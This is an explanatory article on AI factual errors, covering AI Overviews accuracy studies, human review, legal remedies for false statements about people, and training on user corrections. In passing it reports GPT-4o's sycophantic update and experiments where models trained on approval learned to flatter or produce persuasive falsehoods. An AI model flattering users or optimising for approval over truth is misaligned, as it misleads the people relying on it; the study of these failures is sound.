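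The company also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material and similar violations, so it is a poor measure of ordinary factual mistakes.

### Removals and accuracy in 2026

Google still removes particular results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, which could lead somebody with liver disease to think they were healthy. Google then stopped showing Overviews for the phrases the newspaper had flagged. But Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that "lft reference range", a shorter way of asking the same thing, still produced an Overview.

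That gap may have closed quickly. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no Overviews for any of the variations tested. Google also disputed how many of the answers were wrong, saying in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) that its clinicians had found the information "was not inaccurate" in many instances.

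Broader tests suggest Overviews have become more accurate but still contain many errors. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA's questions. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors, and The Indian Express's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* notes that the AI system Oumi used to check the answers can also make mistakes.

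Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without search in Google's own tests. If those tests used comparable questions, access to web pages prevents far more errors than removing individual results could.

Sims also estimates that there are more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is almost certainly too high. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, and 57 million is a tenth of that, so the estimate assumes that every search produces an Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found one on only 13.7% of the searches they tried. At that rate, the estimate would be about 8 million an hour, which is still very rough because neither study used a representative sample of searches.

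Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They used a language model to split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% of all claims did not appear on the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with one another.

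These figures measure whether the sources support each claim, not whether the claim is true. They probably overstate how many claims are unsupported, because the researchers couldn't check social media pages and some values, such as temperatures, had changed by the time they read the page. If the social media pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

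About 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, so correcting the claims one at a time would have meant editing more than 4,000 Overviews from this sample alone. Sims points out that Google sometimes generates a different Overview when someone repeats a search seconds later. An editor might therefore correct a text that the next user never sees.

Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to such topics. It's hard to say how much the 2024 changes contributed, because Google gave no accuracy rate when it described them. It said only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature.

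### Reviewing every answer before use

Review before use doesn't depend on complaints. If 2% of a system's answers are wrong and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of the errors, the rate after review is

2% × (1 − 0.70) = 0.6%

Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer fixes 14 of them, leaving 6. The reviewer gives a question that comes up once in ten years the same check as one that comes up every minute.

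The calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a correct answer wrong. If the reviewer did this to 1% of the 980 correct answers, it would add about 10 errors to the 6 that remained, bringing the final error rate to about 1.6% and removing most of the benefit.

The 70% is an assumption too. In normal work nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed, so researchers need material with known errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. They measured how far the experts' revised marks were from fair ones. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the study tests the usual reassurance about AI, "don't worry, a human will check its work".

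*Bias in the Loop* used a task closer to checking facts. Its 2,784 participants were asked to check numbers that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports against the original tables, and to accept or flag each one. The experiment varied the quality of the AI's first three suggestions, because good early suggestions might make people less careful later. An operator could test its own reviewers similarly by putting known errors into the drafts and counting how many they catch.

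Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often look wrong on the page, which makes them easier to catch than a plausible false fact, such as a wrong birthday. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the review, because the clinician has to remember what the draft left out.

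Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI-written notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which software wrote notes from recorded visits. Among the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. The untouched notes may have been correct, so these figures don't measure how many errors doctors missed.

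### Anchoring and the cost in time

Reading a draft can also influence the reviewer's judgement, an effect called anchoring. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a controlled study in which people labelled material with and without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident and pulled their choices toward the AI's, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers scored the same AI against the labels people had approved, its performance appeared to improve. The tasks were subjective, so anchoring may be weaker where a reviewer can look up the answer.

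Reviewers can also make good drafts worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people edited it, often because they changed good drafts back toward the average. Tallam and Fuqua both summarise other people's experiments, so their accounts are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

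One way to reduce anchoring is to have the reviewer answer the question before seeing the draft. For Kalai's birthday, the reviewer would look up the date first and then compare it with the chatbot's answer. This loses much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

Even ordinary review takes a lot of time. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, reviewing a million chatbot answers would take 75,000 hours, or a day's work for more than 9,000 people. Making the 56,000 corrections in the invented example would be a one-time task of 4,200 hours. Real fact-checks could take much longer, which would raise both figures.

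Review is more practical where somebody would otherwise have written the text from scratch, but even there it may not save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

### Low stakes and high stakes

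Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm one wrong answer can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a single bad output can do more harm than later training can repair.

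Christiano was writing about how to make AI systems act as people want, not specifically about factual answers. He argues that in low-stakes settings developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case. When users start asking new kinds of question, the model may do badly at first, but it will improve once the developers train it on those questions. The losses in the meantime are small because each decision matters little.

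His formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the delay before the model can learn from a decision, and T is the number of decisions. If T grows from 10,000 to a million, the limit on the total loss grows tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a personal note that restates the idea, suggests a delay of one to three months. If one decision could be disastrous, ρ is so large that the limit offers no protection.

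Training on ratings suits a trivia chatbot better than correcting single answers does. A wrong birthday usually does little harm, and a lower error rate also helps with questions that nobody has reported. Correcting single answers can cut the time it takes to fix an error from months to minutes, but only for the facts that somebody corrects.

If a wrong first answer about a liver test leads a patient to skip treatment, correcting that answer later or training on a rating of it comes too late for that patient. The operator should therefore have such answers reviewed before use, or withhold them when nobody can review them. Training still helps by reducing the number of errors that reach the reviewer. If the errors that remain after review would still be intolerable, the operator needs further safeguards or shouldn't use the system for that purpose.

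The argument for relying on training in low-stakes settings has gaps, some of which Christiano acknowledges. The mathematical guarantee holds for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a poor solution just because it beats similar ones. Training neural networks isn't a convex problem, but he expects similar behaviour from them, partly because the experiments he knows of are consistent with it. He also assumes that developers have a good objective to train on. If raters reward persuasive falsehoods, further training can make the errors worse, even if each one is small.

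Christiano also warns that even when no single decision matters much, things can go badly wrong through many small steps that nobody recognises as harmful, if people can't understand what AI systems are doing. A commenter on his post thinks existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update is hard to reconcile with that view. However, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is roughly how Christiano expects low-stakes failures to go.

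The operator also has to decide which questions are high-stakes, often without knowing who is asking. "What is the normal range for liver blood tests?" could come from a student revising for an exam or a patient reading their own test results.

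## What can a person demand when a model states something false about them?

Somebody whom a chatbot has falsely called a murderer needs it to stop saying so, no matter who asks or how they word the question. A lower overall error rate does little for that person. European Union law gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, and Canadian privacy law contains a similar right. German courts have ordered AI companies to stop spreading particular falsehoods. OpenAI has mostly responded to such demands by blocking answers or having ChatGPT search the web. Whether a company must also change the model itself is still in dispute.

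### The duty of accuracy in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies handle personal data, or information about identifiable people. EU law has required such data to be accurate since 1995, according to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), a statement by the Vienna privacy campaign group noyb. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR now obliges a company to take "every reasonable" step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, people can demand that a company rectify false data about them, and under Article 15, they can demand to know what data it holds about them and where that data came from.

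These rules suit ordinary records. If a bank has the wrong birthday for a customer, an employee can look up the entry and change it, but a chatbot that states the wrong birthday may have no such entry to change.

It is also unclear whether every invented statement is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen says this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, a story in which Adam Kalai robs a bank on the moon probably wouldn't count, but a false birthday in a biography probably would.

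### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. By noyb's account, OpenAI refused, saying it couldn't correct the data. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

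Schrems could therefore either let ChatGPT keep giving a false birthday for him or disappear from its answers entirely. A total block might suit a private person who would rather not appear there anyway, but a public figure would lose a lot just to remove one date.

noyb's complaint points to another possible remedy. The group objected that ChatGPT gave wrong dates instead of telling users that it lacked the information. An abstention would have removed the false statement without anyone having to teach the model the right date.

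noyb also said that OpenAI had not disclosed what data about Schrems it processed, where the data came from or who had received it. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to comply with the law and to fine it. One of its lawyers, Maartje de Graaf, argued that nobody should use a system to generate data about individuals if it can't produce accurate results. On that view, the technical difficulty of correcting a model is a reason not to use it for this purpose, and doesn't excuse the error.

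### A false murder conviction

The second complaint concerned a much more harmful falsehood about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge. But the answer gave his real home town and the right number of sons, and according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), even the age gap between the two invented victims resembled the real one. A reader who recognised these details might well have believed the rest.

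Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict OpenAI's use of his data, and suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked who someone was. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), published with the complaint, states that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The complaint itself says only that the false answer might have become less likely. The more cautious claim seems justified, because neither document reports how many times anyone repeated the question. Web search did not change text that ChatGPT had already written, and the original conversation was still available.

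noyb's remaining objection is that the false data may still be inside the model. It argues that nobody can be sure the data has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally just as much as to data it shares.

The group wanted Norway's data protection authority to decide the case. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office, where most of the staff it could identify worked in sales and customer support, had no real control over the model. But the case went to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. About 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending and had no entries after 30 June.

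The Irish commission has closed at least one other complaint against OpenAI without ruling on the model. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who complained in the Netherlands about access to their data, not its accuracy. OpenAI said it could search its training data for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but had no index linking the data to people. OpenAI didn't find the person's email address, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The person had earlier told OpenAI they were dissatisfied, but didn't answer the commission's final letter, so the commission treated the dispute as resolved.

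### What Canadian regulators found on accuracy

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) explains that federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its purpose, so not every answer has to be right. A mistake in a wedding speech therefore matters less than one made in assessing a job application.

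OpenAI couldn't show how accurate its models were about people because it had never measured this. In its tests on nine other subjects, such as history and science, GPT-4 was 70 to 80% accurate and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. When the regulators asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI cited an outside study in which ChatGPT had a hallucination rate of 3%. That study tested only summaries of documents supplied to the model, not what ChatGPT states about people without a source document.

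The regulators also found OpenAI's warnings inadequate. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey type below the box where users type, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources that a user could check. In one test, the model generated a false statement that an academic had taken part in a research project, and repeated it when the investigators asked for confirmation.

The federal and Alberta regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's regulator reached the same conclusion only for answers used to make a decision about a person or passed to another organisation. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy, because its rule covers only information used to make such decisions.

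The findings also quote an OpenAI co-founder, who told the press that before launching ChatGPT, the company had checked that its models seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than others in its "limited evaluations". But a model that makes fewer errors than its competitors can still falsely call Holmen a murderer.

OpenAI has since published tests of its models' accuracy about people. On PersonQA, a set of questions about individuals, models without web access scored between 15.5% and 70%, averaging 41%. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote biographies of notable people, its hallucination rate was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. The two tasks differ, so these figures don't measure progress from one model to the next. They also provide little evidence of accuracy about private people, who seldom appear in the text that models learn from.

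### How OpenAI handles a request for correction

A person who wants OpenAI to correct a false statement can write to it by email or through its privacy portal. OpenAI described the rest of the procedure to the regulators:

1. The person supplies links to the conversation and enough detail to show what is wrong.
2. OpenAI checks that the information really concerns that person.
3. It checks whether the model produces the statement, and considers factors such as whether the person is a public figure.
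4. If the statement is false, OpenAI may try to correct it by fine-tuning the model.
5. If that isn't possible, it puts the person's verified details, such as their name, on a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering prompts that contain them or including them in its answers.

The regulators accepted that OpenAI could hardly guarantee that a model would never repeat a falsehood, and that blocking might be the only workable alternative. But if someone has a common name and OpenAI's identity check can't establish that the statement is about them, OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks it. OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happens. All four regulators found that, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information about themselves.

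OpenAI then told the regulators about two newer measures. After someone requests a correction, it can prompt the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. It can also block one detail about a public figure while ChatGPT continues to give accurate information about them. The second measure seems to answer the 2024 complaint quite well, since it could remove Schrems's false birthday without blocking other information about him, although it wouldn't supply the right date.

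The search measure will probably help well-known people most, because there may be no reliable web pages about a private person for the model to find. When discussing accuracy in general, the regulators noted that the search isn't always active and so doesn't fully resolve their concerns. On correction requests, however, the federal commissioner accepted that the new measures, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, give people an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT tells others about them.

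The federal commissioner therefore considers the complaint conditionally resolved, so OpenAI must still carry out its promises. Quebec took the same view of individual rights. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, British Columbia and Alberta consider the complaint unresolved because OpenAI trained on material from the web without the consent their laws require. Correcting individual answers can't fix that. OpenAI disputes the findings but has agreed to send the regulators quarterly progress reports.

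### Court orders against particular statements

People and organisations can also go to court to protect their reputations, which has brought quicker results in Germany. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI after the account of its chatbot Grok on the social network X falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, received public money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim.

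The order may be narrower than that. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a ban on spreading the statement through Grok's X account. If the ban goes no further, the same falsehood in a private chat with Grok might not breach it. Hogan Lovells also notes that Campact found out about the statement only because the exchange was public. An association would find it much harder to discover what a chatbot tells users in private.

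In 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Overviews had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the cited pages made that connection. The publishers had demanded by letter that Google stop, but Google didn't respond adequately.

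Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court rejected this argument and held that the Overviews were Google's own statements. Germany's highest civil court had treated search engines more leniently because they only help people find what others have written. The Munich court found that this reasoning doesn't cover text that Google's own system writes.

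A document on the Bavarian legal site Gesetze Bayern (2026), apparently the judgment, lists the statements that Google may not repeat in an Overview. They include claims that one publisher lures customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, keeps demanding money after they have paid, and often changes its name. The court rejected the rest of the publishers' application. The bans concern what Google tells the public, so Google could presumably comply by using a reliable filter, without changing the model.

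Google stressed that the ruling was not yet final, and by mid-June it was challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Both German orders are temporary injunctions, which courts grant to prevent harm before a full trial.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people write. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that this wouldn't protect a company whose model made up an accusation. Even without that protection, a claimant would still have to prove defamation. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that courts have decided few such cases so far.

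### Does hiding a false statement correct it?

noyb's case against hiding a falsehood is partly legal and partly practical. If the GDPR covers what a model holds internally, a company that blocks a false statement has restricted access to the data without rectifying it. Filters and searches can also fail, and a business that uses the same model in its own product may not have the same safeguards.

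OpenAI replies that there is nothing in the model to take out and correct. Canadian regulators had recommended that it "untrain" its models on data it had collected without consent, or show why it couldn't. OpenAI told them that each training step depends on the earlier ones and that it has no record of which data changed which parameter. It has since retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, so their parameters are no longer in use, but it did not do this to correct any one person's data.

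The disagreement depends partly on whether a model stores a false statement or makes it up when asked. ChatGPT may have invented the murders when Holmen asked, much as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have guessed at Kalai's birthday. If so, ChatGPT tends to invent biographies for people it has little information about, but contains no false record of Holmen in particular. noyb's description fits better when a model keeps repeating the same falsehood, for example because it has learned to confuse two people.

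This distinction affects which remedies can work. OpenAI now masks private people's names in its training data, and the Canadian regulators accept that this may keep false information out of later models. But masking also removes true information about them. A model trained without Holmen's name could still invent a biography for him unless it has learned to abstain.

Changing the model wouldn't guarantee the right answer either. The fine-tuning that noyb requests could fail when the question changes, as other edits often have, and even complete retraining could result in a different false story.

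The phrase "every reasonable step" can support either side. OpenAI can argue that retraining a model for one person is unreasonable when a search or a block stops the falsehood. noyb can answer that a company shouldn't benefit from choosing a technology it can't correct. But noyb's complaint asks for a model that "produces accurate results" about Holmen, and outsiders can check that only by looking at the model's answers.

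Someone who wants to protect their reputation should therefore first ask for evidence about the model's answers. The company could test the answer as researchers test other corrections, by varying the question, with web search both on and off. If the falsehood never appears, other people are very unlikely to read it, even if the model's parameters still contain it. Passing these tests would not satisfy noyb's reading of the GDPR. The Irish commission could decide in Holmen's case whether that reading is right, or it could close the complaint as it closed the Dutch one, with a promise about future models.

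## Can a correction also be used to train the model?

A company that has corrected one answer can also train the next version of the model on the correction, then ask it the same question before release. The immediate fix protects people who ask about the same fact, and the training may improve answers that nobody has complained about. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately and have seldom measured their effect on factual accuracy. Their results suggest that corrections are useful for training once somebody has checked them, but training on unchecked reactions can make a model worse.

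### From complaint to fix, training example and test

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot wrongly gave 15 June as Adam Kalai's birthday. An employee finds the right date in a reliable source and adds it to a store of corrections, which the chatbot consults when somebody asks about Kalai. The correction helps from the next question onwards if the lookup finds it.

The company also keeps the question, the false answer and the right answer as a training example. It can fine-tune the next version on the right answer, or use the two answers as a pair for direct preference optimisation. Both methods are poor ways to add facts, so the example may be more useful if the company replaces the date in the right answer with "I don't know" and supplies Kalai's birthday from the store.

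Finally, the company adds the question to a set of tests that it runs on every new version, to catch errors that return after later training. Programmers do the same with fixed bugs and call it regression testing. The tester should ask the question with the stored correction switched on, to see what users will get, and again with it switched off, to see whether the model itself has improved.

These tests can mislead in two ways. If the training data contained the same question, a right answer may only show that the model memorised that wording, so the company should keep some corrections out of training. A new version could also answer every question that drew a complaint correctly while making more errors on other questions, so the company still needs a fresh sample of questions to estimate the error rate.

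### Corrections in machine translation

Machine translation researchers studied this kind of feedback before chatbots became common. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained a translation model on feedback from eBay's users. The users' five-star ratings were too unreliable to improve the model significantly, but feedback inferred from how people behaved in a search task across two languages did improve it. This may be because people who need a translation often can't read the original, so they have trouble rating the translation but can tell whether a search found what they wanted.

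*Correct Me If You Can* (2020) considers more specific feedback, in which people either correct a translation or only mark the wrong words. Earlier studies had simulated such markings by comparing machine translations with human ones. The paper's method trains the model only after people have finished giving feedback, so researchers can inspect and filter the feedback first. A company that corrects chatbot answers could likewise publish each fix immediately and check the record of it before the next training run.

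A later pilot study, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), reused old corrections without any training. The researchers built a database of English texts about information technology, each with a German machine translation, human error markings and a corrected version. For a new translation with marked errors, the system retrieved similar examples and put them in the prompt. The language model could then correct the marked words specifically, because it had already learned enough German to find better ones. Marking a wrong birthday, however, doesn't give the model the correct date if it hasn't learned it.

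### Training on written comments

A written comment can also produce a training example if a model uses it to revise the answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, the researchers themselves wrote 100 comments on summaries of Reddit posts. After training on the revised summaries, GPT-3 produced summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones about half the time.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this with hired annotators and up to 5,000 summaries. Annotators described the most important fault in each summary, such as a factual error or an omission. A model then rated how well different revisions of the summary followed the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the top-rated one. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after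 fine-tuning on summaries the annotators had written. The difference is within the margin of error, which suggests that comments can work about as well as complete rewrites.

With only 100 comments, the trained model did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues think the earlier result was different partly because the researchers' own comments had often spelled out what the better summary should contain.

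The chosen revisions fixed the main fault only 57.4% of the time, so many of the training examples probably still contained the error an annotator had pointed out. A company that turns complaints into training data should check the revised answer as well as the complaint.

Comments and comparisons also worked better together. The same annotators had chosen the better of two other summaries of each post, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on comments, judges preferred that summary to a human one 50.8% of the time.

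### When an AI judge misses the correction

Newer models are better at using comments. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and maths. For example, they replaced the name of a software library with that of a related one. They then asked two models to revise the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

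| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says that there is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the full correction.)

Even just saying "that's wrong" helped, but a full correction helped much more, especially with the smaller model. The researchers also used complaints from real conversations. They first had a model discard complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which left about half. Those raised the rate of successful fixes from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

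The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare revisions made with and without feedback. They included only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not. For planted errors, the judge chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and 80.9% when Qwen did. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge's choices seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

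A company that lets an AI judge choose its training examples could therefore discard the corrections its model most needs. Giving the judge the right answer should help. When a judge in the same study was given the full correction and asked whether a revision followed it, its verdicts on planted errors agreed well with people's (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was only 0.24 for real complaints, partly because many didn't contain the solution, so the figures for real conversations are less certain. Storing the verified date with each test question makes sense, because the judge then only has to compare the model's answer with it.

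Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on them. They expect the benefit to carry over to training.

### Training on users' reactions

Most users never write a correction. Meta collected simpler feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, from users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used 94,428 of these reactions and 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers.

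A reward model trained on users' reactions predicted whether crowdworkers would call a message good with 80.7% accuracy. One trained on the much smaller set of crowdworkers' judgements reached 88.8%, and adding filtered user reactions raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favours the model trained on crowdworkers' judgements, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. The two groups often disagreed. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, crowdworkers rated 53.2% as good.

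Training a small version of the chatbot directly on users' reactions did not significantly improve it. Results improved when a reward model, trained on both groups' ratings, labelled the chatbot's messages, including those nobody had rated. The final model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. Evaluators mostly judged whether replies were sensible, relevant and appropriate, so these figures are weak evidence about factual accuracy.

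Developers can also infer a rating from what the user writes next. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes to a model, which tried to select the right ones from a set of ten. After each round of games, the researchers used the original model to judge from the conversations which moves people had approved of, then retrained the model on those moves. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82% without any separate ratings.

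The players in that game knew which shapes the model should select. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) shows what can happen when reactions are less informative. A small model with 600 million parameters worked as a shopping assistant for simulated customers. Every night, the system trained the model on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score on a separate set of tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read the customers' reactions. One version counted polite thanks after a failed purchase as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A stricter version ignored unclear reactions. For two weeks, four of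 its five runs did nearly as well as those with the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their training examples were correct. The cause is unknown.

In another experiment, simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order correctly, so they thanked it for work it had got wrong. 80% of the conversations selected for training were failures. After training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%.

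The models were small and the users were simulated, and the shopping assistant mostly learned to complete a purchase. But people who ask a chatbot for a fact are often in the same position as those customers, and may thank it for a false answer.

### Ratings with two jobs on Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write these notes and rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Since September 2025, AI models have also been able to propose notes. A rating of an AI-written note affects whether X shows that note and can also help train the model that writes later ones.

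A majority of favourable ratings isn't enough for a note to appear. The algorithm looks for "bridging" notes, which people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula, which in words is

predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

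The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, using viewpoints to account for as much of the ratings as possible. Only the note's helpfulness counts towards whether it is shown.

In a simplified example, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the first two terms add up to 0.5 for every rater. Suppose 90 raters from a camp with a viewpoint of +1 find a note helpful, and 10 from a camp with a viewpoint of −1 don't. A note viewpoint of 0.5 explains all these ratings (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so the note's helpfulness is 0 despite its 90% approval. If all 100 raters find the note helpful, viewpoints can't explain the ratings, and its helpfulness is 0.5.

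This protects against one-sided rating, but two camps can still share a false belief.

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training AI writers on the same ratings. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a new note, and the reward would be the note's helpfulness, calculated from those predictions. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive but untrue notes, with evidence that looks solid for almost any claim. It could also adopt a bland style that offends nobody, or produce more notes than people have time to rate.

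X now runs an AI writer for Community Notes, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models is a version of the chatbot Grok with extra training on what people had found helpful. Over four weeks in June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful enough for everyone to see, while its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

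The system also uses ratings without retraining the model. If early ratings suggest that a note will fail, the system deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings. Before submitting a new note, it compares the draft with 100 of its recent successes and 100 recent failures, which were either rejected by raters or deleted by the system because of their ratings. It discards drafts that repeat a specific earlier mistake. This resembles keeping corrections as tests, except that the system checks each draft instead of each new version of the model.

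These results come from the team that runs Community Notes, and they measure how people rated the notes, not whether the notes were true. The team acknowledges that its comparison of writing techniques is limited, so it is unclear how much training on ratings contributed. The ratings also help to train the writer, select its notes and measure its success. If raters share a mistake, the training, selection and measurement will all reward it, much as users' approval did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

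### False corrections, private data and too many complaints

Some people will submit false corrections, by mistake or on purpose. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations as adversarial because they contained many offensive or otherwise unsafe messages, although much of the feedback in them seemed genuine. To filter the feedback, they trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the ratings in the rest. They removed all feedback from users whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

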